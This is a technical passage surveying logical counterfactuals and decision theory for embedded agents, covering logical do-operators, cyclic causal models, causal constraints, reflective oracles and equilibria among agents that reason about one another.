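An ordinary intervention doesn't raise this question. Whatever lies downstream of a physical act is in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet and has nothing to forget. In a logical graph, she may already have seen something that depends on her decision. The *logical do-operator*, which sets a logical node, therefore involves two choices: whether to cut the arrows into the node, and whether to forget the facts downstream of it. After that, the agent conditions on the node having the value she is considering. The four versions give these verdicts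 about the hitchhiker:

| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Refuse | Pay |
| Keep incoming arrows | Refuse | Pay |

Keeping both the arrows and the facts gives evidential decision theory (EDT). Keeping the arrows but forgetting the facts gives a form of EDT that ignores whatever the agent has learned about the effects of her decision. Cutting the arrows but keeping the facts resembles the updateful FDT of MacDermott and colleagues, which takes both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Cutting the arrows and forgetting the facts comes closest to FDT as its authors describe it. Hebbar leans towards this last version, but is unsure whether cutting the arrows is right.

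An agent who forgets only the facts that depend on her decision does not ignore everything she has learned. In a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a digit of π, the digit does not depend on her decision, so she doesn't forget it, and she refuses to pay. Hebbar says she would pay only if she also ranked her options by what she believed before she worked out the digit.

Leong also bases counterfactuals on forgetting, and applies the idea to the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that searches for proofs may take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill because of a spurious proof. If the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise, it can compare the possible values of p without that risk. On his view, the chicken rule (the agent takes any action it can prove it won't take) is a trick for behaving as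 though the agent had forgotten. Hebbar's rule for what to forget is more definite than Leong's, but an agent can apply it only if it already knows which facts are downstream.

### Three sources of arrows

The agent could infer the graph from its own model of the world. An agent with limited time to think has to act while unsure about many mathematical facts, so its model should already assign probabilities to combinations of them. The agent could look for conditional independences in those probabilities.

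These don't always reveal the direction of an arrow. If all we know is that an algorithm's choice and a prediction tend to match, either could come first. Hebbar acknowledges this but expects that a richer set of variables will usually contain a pattern that settles the direction. For example, suppose the agent is also unsure whether the predictor's program has a bug. The bug is independent of the algorithm's choice, but they become dependent once we know the prediction, since a prediction that doesn't match the choice is evidence of a bug. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern means that the choice and the bug both have arrows pointing to the prediction.

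The method works only while the agent is unsure of the facts involved. An agent that has already worked out its choice must forget the answer but remember how other facts depend on it. Hebbar has no specific proposal for this, but suggests that in practice one might return the model to an earlier state or erase particular arguments.

A logical inductor makes the idea of an earlier state more precise because it has a list of prices for each day. The agent could go back to a day when it didn't yet know the fact in question, but this would also remove whatever the inductor has learned since, including any relations between facts. The agent therefore needs a day when the inductor had learned the relevant relation but not the fact itself. The theorems about learning make it plausible that such a day exists for questions in a long series of similar ones, such as what a program outputs for each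 input. They guarantee much less about a single question, such as how a particular predictor's forecast depends on this agent's choice.

The third source doesn't require the agent to be uncertain. Let K(X) be the length of the shortest program that outputs a string X. The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

where K(X, Y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. If this quantity is positive, the strings have something in common that a program can use to save space. Hebbar applies the same idea to proofs. Two facts are dependent if proving both together takes less than proving each separately. Since people are often confident of things they can't prove, he would extend the definition to heuristic arguments, which give good reasons for a claim without proving it.

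One commenter objects that having a proof of A can never make B harder to prove, so the measure can't show that one statement is evidence against another. This may not matter, because a graph only needs to show whether two statements are dependent. For example, "the program outputs 0" is evidence against "the program outputs 1", but one run of the program settles both, so the arguments that establish whether each statement is true still overlap.

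Determining which fact depends on the other is a more serious difficulty, because overlap between two arguments is symmetrical. Many of the implications that connect mathematical facts can also be read in either direction. For example, "if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, some elliptic curve is not modular" is equivalent to "if every elliptic curve is modular, Fermat's Last Theorem is true", so either fact could seem to come first. To find a direction, the agent would need a version of the measure that takes account of a third fact, as conditional independence does.

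In practice, Hebbar would draw a graph that seems right, check it against the conditional independences, and revise it until it matches them. If the agent already knows too much, it would rewind its model or compare heuristic arguments. He says that a proper formal theory would have to work without the initial intuitive guess.

### Double counting and logical XOR blackmail

Under FDT, one decision governs every copy of the agent. This can lead to bad bets if the agent also treats its own existence as evidence for possibilities that contain more copies of it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. According to the *self-indication assumption*, she should give tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes, because tails produces twice as many wakings.

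Suppose that, each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Her choice will be the same at every waking, so an agent following EDT or FDT counts two wins if the coin landed tails:

2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 ≈ $0.33

She therefore takes the bet. But before the experiment, she could have calculated that this policy loses money on average:

½ × $2 − ½ × $3 = −$0.50

She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. Hebbar notes that she would accept odds of up to four to one, when only two to one is justified.

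His remedy is for the agent never to update its probabilities on observations, though it may still update on mathematical arguments. The agent then keeps the probability of tails at ½ and refuses the bet. The remedy depends on a distinction between arguments and observations that Hebbar calls arbitrary and ugly. If the agent works out a sum in its head, it has followed an argument, but if it reads the answer from a calculator, it has made an observation.

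Causal decision theory (CDT) generally avoids double counting, because it evaluates a decision only by what that one act causes. Hebbar still rejects it, partly because of a case in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. If at least two copies press a button, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one does, it loses $1. All three copies must do the same thing, so the penalty can never occur. Yet an agent that follows CDT and expects the other copies not to press will not press either, to avoid the penalty. Hebbar grants that FDT also considers impossible situations, but finds this result much less reasonable.

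Another of Hebbar's cases, *logical XOR blackmail*, gives different results under two versions of the logical do-operator. Early in life, you find a proof that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't cause you to survive, even in the logical sense. According to Hebbar, you keep your $10 if you cut the incoming arrows and forget downstream facts, but you burn it if you only forget the downstream facts.

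The second verdict depends on where the theorem belongs in the graph. It assumes that the link between burning and survival runs through something upstream of your decision. If you treat the theorem as a consequence of the two facts it mentions, it lies downstream, so you would forget it too and might have no reason left to burn the money.

Hebbar considers several responses. An agent could burn the money because doing so is good evidence of survival, or refuse because burning it doesn't cause survival. It could also refuse because it would have wanted to commit to refusing before finding the proof. He also considers that the case may be impossible. In ordinary XOR blackmail, the agent learns of the link from a trustworthy predictor's letter, but an agent that never updates on observations can't learn of it that way. It would have to deduce the link by pure reasoning, and it is hard to see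 how it could do so unless one fact really depended on the other. Hebbar is unsure whether his own intuitions favour evidence or logical causes.

### Exact relations and four equal worlds

Garrabrant recalls that finding arrows between mathematical facts was one of the first uses he and his colleagues considered for logical induction. They thought of doing this with causal graphs, but he now believes that approach was bound to fail because so many mathematical facts are exact functions of others.

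Suppose one variable is a program's output, a second is whether the output is even, and a third is related to the output only through whether it is even. These variables behave like the list of numbers, its mean and the noisy reading of the mean, whose independences no causal graph can fully represent. Leaving out one of the variables would avoid the problem. But the truth values of any two statements A and B fix those of other statements, such as "A and B" and "A or B". Someone would have to decide which statements get a node, and that decision could determine which arrows the agent finds.

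Factored sets allow exact relations but have trouble with four equally likely worlds. Such worlds arise when an agent hasn't yet worked out whether its program will cooperate or whether some distant digit of π is odd, gives each possible answer a probability of 50%, and sees no connection between the two questions. We can say the two answers match if the program cooperates and the digit is odd, or if the program defects and the digit is even.

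| Program | Digit | Match? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Odd | Yes | 1/4 |
| Cooperates | Even | No | 1/4 |
| Defects | Odd | No | 1/4 |
| Defects | Even | Yes | 1/4 |

The act, the digit and whether they match are related in the same way as two fair coin flips and whether those match. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. A factored set therefore can't represent all three independences, and the probabilities don't show which are accidental.

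The choice of factors matters for the agent's decision. If the factors are the act and the digit of π, changing the act leaves the digit alone, as it should. If they are the act and the match, changing the act while holding the match fixed changes the digit.

One can dismiss this case as a coincidence with physical coins, because they are rarely exactly fair. But for a logical inductor, 50% is the right price for a yes-or-no question when the answer to half of all similar questions is yes and it can find no further pattern. Garrabrant expects the uniform distribution to appear many times in logical induction, at least approximately. Small departures from it might break the tie, but they could come from how the inductor calculates its prices rather than from how the facts depend on each other.

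### Arrows that theorists draw themselves

Philosophers of science have used graphs of mathematical facts for a different purpose, to show how mathematics can help explain physical events. A standard example is a cicada that emerges every 13 years. Because 13 is prime, the cicada rarely coincides with predators that have shorter cycles. It would meet a predator with a four-year cycle only once every 52 years, whereas a cicada with a 12-year cycle would meet that predator every time the cicada emerged. This explanation seems to imply that if 13 had not been prime, the cicadas would have had a different life cycle.

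*How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017) uses structural equations to model the physical effects of impossible changes to mathematics, such as 13 not being prime. As in FDT, the theorist sets a mathematical fact to a value it can't have and works out what would follow. The theorist draws the arrows from their understanding of the case rather than inferring them from patterns of independence, so the method doesn't require anyone to be unsure whether 13 is prime.

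The theorist also has to decide how much of mathematics to leave unchanged. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* argues that the change supposed in Baron and colleagues' example from number theory alters the structure of the numbers, so the claim is no longer about the natural numbers. The paper adds that the supposition then becomes difficult to connect with its physical consequence. A defender could reply that an intervention is meant to leave everything upstream unchanged, but would then need a principled way to say which facts about 13 are upstream of its being prime.

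Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that explanations based on impossible mathematics face three problems that ordinary counterfactual explanations do not. Baron later proposed a different counterfactual theory, which *A Scheme Foiled* (2023) criticises for failing to meet three requirements for any account of how mathematics explains physical facts. These objections concern explanation, so an agent could still suppose impossible mathematics to compare its options, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but it would need some reason to trust the comparisons.

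Arrows can also come from a proof. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* represents the steps of a proof with the equations of an acyclic causal model, and one statement can then count as a cause of another within that model. The arrows run from earlier steps to later ones. But many theorems have several proofs, and a premise in one may be a conclusion in another. An agent that took its arrows from proofs would need a reason to prefer one proof, especially if the choice affected what it should do.

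## Models that allow loops: cyclic equations, constraints and reflective oracles

Several of the proposals avoid loops. A mechanised graph makes the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule rather than her act, and Garrabrant replaces a forecast with a coarser variable that can come earlier. The opposite strategy is to keep the loop and look for values that satisfy every dependency in it. Economists do this when they model price as depending on demand and demand as depending on price.

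### Equations with a cycle

If a structural causal model has no cycles, we can solve its equations one at a time, and each setting of the background variables gives exactly one solution. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, study models that may have cycles, where we have to solve several equations together. In their simplest example, each of two variables equals the other, so any number is a solution. If we change one equation to make the first variable equal the second plus 1, there is no solution.

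The same things can happen with a prediction and an act, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Let A be 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 if she takes both, and let F be 1 if the predictor foresees one-boxing and 0 otherwise. If the predictor is infallible, the equation for F is F := A. Suppose the agent learns the prediction before she acts.

| Equation for the act | Solutions | Result of do(A = 1) | Result of do(F = 0) |
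|---|---|---|---|
| A := 1 | One: A = F = 1 | F = 1 | A = 1 |
| A := F | Two: both 1 or both 0 | F = 1 | A = 0 |
| A := 1 − F | None | F = 1 | A = 1 |

Intervening on either variable cuts an arrow and breaks the loop, so each intervention in the table has exactly one result, even for the contrary agent in the last row.

An intervention can also turn a model with a unique solution into one with several solutions or none. Let M be 1 if the agent's mood is contrary and 0 if it is normal. She does the opposite of the prediction in a contrary mood and conforms to it in a normal one. Suppose being expected to take both boxes is what makes her contrary, so M := 1 − F. The only solution is that the predictor foresees one-boxing, her mood is normal and she takes one box. But do(M = 0) leaves two solutions and do(M = 1) leaves none. Bongers and colleagues give a numerical example in which one intervention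 removes every solution and a second makes the equations solvable again.

The first row of the table doesn't really contain a loop, because the agent ignores the prediction. If she responds to it and the predictor is infallible, these two equations always have either two solutions or none. A cycle can have exactly one solution if only one of its arrows is active at a time. Suppose a coin toss decides who goes first. On heads, the agent takes one box and the predictor then reports her choice. On tails, the predictor announces two-boxing and the agent responds. The graph has arrows in both directions, but the equations have one solution for each result of the toss, even if the agent is contrary.

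Bongers and colleagues call a model *simple* if, for every subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution given everything else. Simple models keep many of the convenient properties of models without cycles. Every intervention yields a single probability distribution, and d-separation still works if the variables are discrete or the equations linear. In other simple models, a modified rule called σ-separation replaces it. But a model in which the agent responds to an infallible forecast of her act is not simple, so these guarantees don't apply to it.

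In the cyclic model, the equation F := A makes the act a cause of the prediction. So do(A = 1) fills the box and do(A = 0) empties it, and causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking one box. A causal theorist will reject the equation because the prediction comes before the act.

Bongers and colleagues allow cycles so that a model can describe the equilibrium of a process that has no loops over time. For example, today's price affects tomorrow's demand, which affects the price the day after. A model of the equilibrium leaves out the separate days, so price and demand each depend on the other. This justification doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor makes one prediction and never revises it. A better fit would be an election forecast that pollsters keep updating as voters react to it. If the voters always did the opposite of the latest forecast, the updates would never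 settle, and the equations for the equilibrium would have no solution.

### Variables tied by a constraint

A perfect predictor's forecast always matches the act, but we may not want to say that either causes the other. Blom, Bongers and Mooij's causal constraints models and Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock's causal models with constraints might seem suited to this case. Garrabrant and colleagues describe both as extending causal models to variables that a constraint relates exactly.

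An ordinary intervention on a variable defined by other variables can produce a contradiction. For example, we might set the mean of the list (2, 4) to 5 without changing the numbers. A constraint linking the mean to the numbers rules out every combination in which they don't match.

We could similarly write a perfect prediction as the constraint F = A. This avoids claiming that the act causes an earlier event. It also suits the twin prisoner's dilemma, where neither twin's act has to come first.

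It is less clear what it would mean to intervene on the act. Suppose the predictor relies on a brain scan, S, so that F := S. The scan showed that the agent would take one box. If we now set A to 0 and keep everything else, there is no solution, because the scan makes F equal to 1 and the constraint makes it equal to 0. There are at least three ways to restore consistency:

- Drop the constraint. The prediction stays at one-boxing and the agent gets $1,001,000, so she should take both boxes. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares call an impossible intervention.
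- Drop the equation F := S. The prediction changes with the act and the agent gets only $1,000, so she should take one box.
- Keep both and let the result of the scan change. She again gets $1,000, but now her brain must have been different before she chose.

The list and its mean raise the same problem, because to increase the mean from 3 to 5, someone has to decide which numbers to change. A constraint specifies which combinations of values are possible, but not which one we should move to when one variable changes. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about this choice, so writing the prediction as a constraint doesn't settle their dispute.

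Garrabrant and colleagues also object that both approaches add constraints to a fixed list of variables, whereas a factored set treats every function of the worlds as a variable. They add that neither approach has a counterpart to d-separation, so there is no similar rule for working out which variables should be independent and checking this against data.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

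The contrary agent's equations have no solution if her act must be either 0 or 1, but they can have one if we look for consistent probabilities instead. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use this idea to let programs reason about one another without contradiction.

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle doesn't solve the problem, because it can't in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

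A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. It follows three rules:

1. If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
2. If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

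1. If 1 − q were greater than ½, the oracle would have to say yes. Then q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would have to say no. Then q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1, also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q is exactly ½. The oracle says yes half the time, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

If the program asked about a probability of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning would give q = 0.7, and the program would output 1 in 30% of cases.

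The oracle is right about the program's probabilities, but its answers don't predict individual outputs. If a forecaster announced the same answer the program received, the program's output would contradict the forecast every time. A reflective oracle therefore describes the contrary agent consistently but doesn't make her act predictable.

Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. Their proof considers proposals, each of which lists how likely the oracle is to say yes to each question and how likely each program is to output 1. Every proposal has a set of new proposals, which give the answers and outputs that would be correct if the original proposal were true. This set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, because the oracle may use any odds when a probability exactly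 equals the threshold. Given this and a continuity condition, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one proposal belongs to its own set, and that proposal describes a reflective oracle. The proof would fail if the oracle always had to give a definite yes or no, since a mixture of the two would not be allowed.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program that outputs 1 with probability

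(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

This quantity is greater than ½ exactly when act 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the quantity exceeds ½, and performs act 1 if the answer is yes. The agent avoids the infinite loop because it never has to run the other agents' programs itself.

Several such agents can share a world. They are ordinary parts of the program that describes it, whereas game theory normally starts with a list of players. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules for the questions they ask. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. In Matching Pennies, each agent chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

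In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents defect even if their programs are identical. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating, or ⅓ more once we divide the payoffs by 3 to fit the scale. If defecting is act 1, the program above outputs 1 with probability (⅓ + 1)/2, or ⅔. The oracle therefore always returns yes, so both agents defect.

The agents defect because each one varies its own act and holds the other's fixed. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that an agent already has a model of what would happen if it performed each act. Their model follows CDT, replacing the agent's output and leaving the rest of the world's program unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who consulted the oracle would correctly foresee two-boxing, and the agent would get $1,000. If the model also replaced the predictor's answer, the agent would take one box and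 get $1 million. The oracle works equally well with both models, so it doesn't determine which one the agent should use.

The oracle also changes the outcome of Death in Damascus. An agent who follows CDT and uses the oracle stays with probability 50.05%, the figure at which Joyce's agent is indifferent. But separate calls to the oracle give independent random answers, so if Death also asks where she will be, he gets the wrong answer about half the time and she survives. In the original story, she is certain to die. The oracle can represent a Death who knows the agent's odds, but not one who can foresee the result of her random choice.

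Fallenstein and colleagues compare their rules with *self-ratification*, a condition that Joyce and Gibbard discuss. An act meets this condition if it still has the best expected consequences once the agent takes into account the evidence that she will perform it. Tossing a coin meets the condition against an opponent who can predict the agent's act, but choosing heads or choosing tails does not.

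### Agents that learn about one another

So far, the agents have known what kind of world they are in. An agent that has to learn this should consider that other agents may be learning about it in turn. AIXI can't do this when the other agent is also an AIXI, because its hypotheses cover only computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable.

Game theorists know this as the *grain of truth problem*, after a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. A player who reasons by Bayesian updating will learn to predict the others if her initial beliefs give some probability to what they do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use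 reflective oracles to construct such a class. It contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable set of beliefs about the class.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they repeat a known game forever. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The players may end up randomising, although Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to. A similar result holds when the players don't know the game but use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

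No program can compute these strategies exactly, but they are *limit-computable*: a program can produce a series of estimates that approaches the right answer, though there may never be a way to tell how close it has come. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents because it is limit-computable. An agent with a deadline can stop the calculation at any time and use the latest estimate, but it may not know whether that estimate is any good. The problem is easier when there are finitely many questions and a limit on how often the programs consult the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find suitable answers in this case by solving an ordinary finite game.

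*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it, so what the agent learns about itself can be evidence about others. For example, two AI systems built from the same base model are likely to behave alike in similar situations. The agents follow evidential decision theory (EDT), so an agent facing an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate.

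Meulemans and colleagues prove three main results:

- If an agent's initial beliefs favour universes with shorter descriptions, its own policy always carries some information about its environment. A universe with similar agents is simpler to describe, because the same piece of program can serve for several of them.
- With reflective oracles, the agents' hypotheses can include every computable universe and still give some probability to the true universe, which contains the agents themselves.
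- Agents that meet this condition converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts are related to everyone else's.

Spohn's dependency equilibria helped inspire this last idea. Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, which uses the true similarities between agents instead of their beliefs about them. The convergence result, however, applies to the subjective version. The difference could matter to an agent that never cooperates, since it may never find out whether its copy would have cooperated too.

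Fallenstein et al. and Meulemans et al. both use reflective oracles to make agents' beliefs about one another consistent. The agents of Fallenstein et al. would defect against a copy of themselves because they evaluate acts by intervention, while those of Meulemans et al. can cooperate because they evaluate acts by conditioning.

### Choosing among several solutions

A program that agrees with the oracle, unlike one that contradicts it, allows more than one consistent set of answers. Suppose a program asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle could consistently say yes every time, no every time, or each half the time, and the rules don't determine which.

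This can be costly when several agents need to coordinate. The game that Spohn and colleagues use, in which matching on the first option pays each player 2 and matching on the second pays 1, has three Nash equilibria:

| Chance that each player chooses the first option | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each equilibrium has its own reflective oracle, so two agents with the same code and beliefs could do well or badly depending on which oracle they have. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. The oracle, rather than the players' own reasoning, therefore makes their expectations agree. Agents with different oracles could expect different equilibria and fail to coordinate.

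If the loop runs through only one agent's beliefs about herself, she may be able to choose the solution. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines a computer that can answer any factual question about the world. Someone asks it, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" Whatever it displays will be false. Another computer could answer correctly, so the difficulty isn't a lack of information. Ismael calls this *negative interference*, because giving the answer makes it false. If the question were whether the computer is about to display "yes", either answer would be true, an example of *positive interference*.

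Ismael argues that both kinds of interference affect people's knowledge of their own future. If you learn what someone expects you to do, you can do something else. When you make a decision, your belief about what you are deciding makes itself true. Earlier evidence about what you would decide then becomes irrelevant, and you can settle the question only by deciding. Ismael concludes that the future is open from the agent's point of view, and that this openness is more than ignorance of something already settled for her.

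Someone outside the situation can still predict what the agent will do, provided the prediction doesn't influence her. Newcomb's original problem meets this condition because the agent doesn't see the prediction before she chooses. In the transparent version, she can see whether the box is full and respond to it. Ismael's argument doesn't show how many boxes to take in either version. Once the agent decides, other evidence about her decision is irrelevant, but an evidential theorist can still treat the decision as evidence about what the predictor did.

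Her argument suggests that having several consistent solutions needn't be a problem for a person deliberating alone. If any decision would make the person's belief about it true, they can choose the best one. In the coordination game, a player can decide to take the first option, but whether they get 2 or nothing also depends on the other player's decision.
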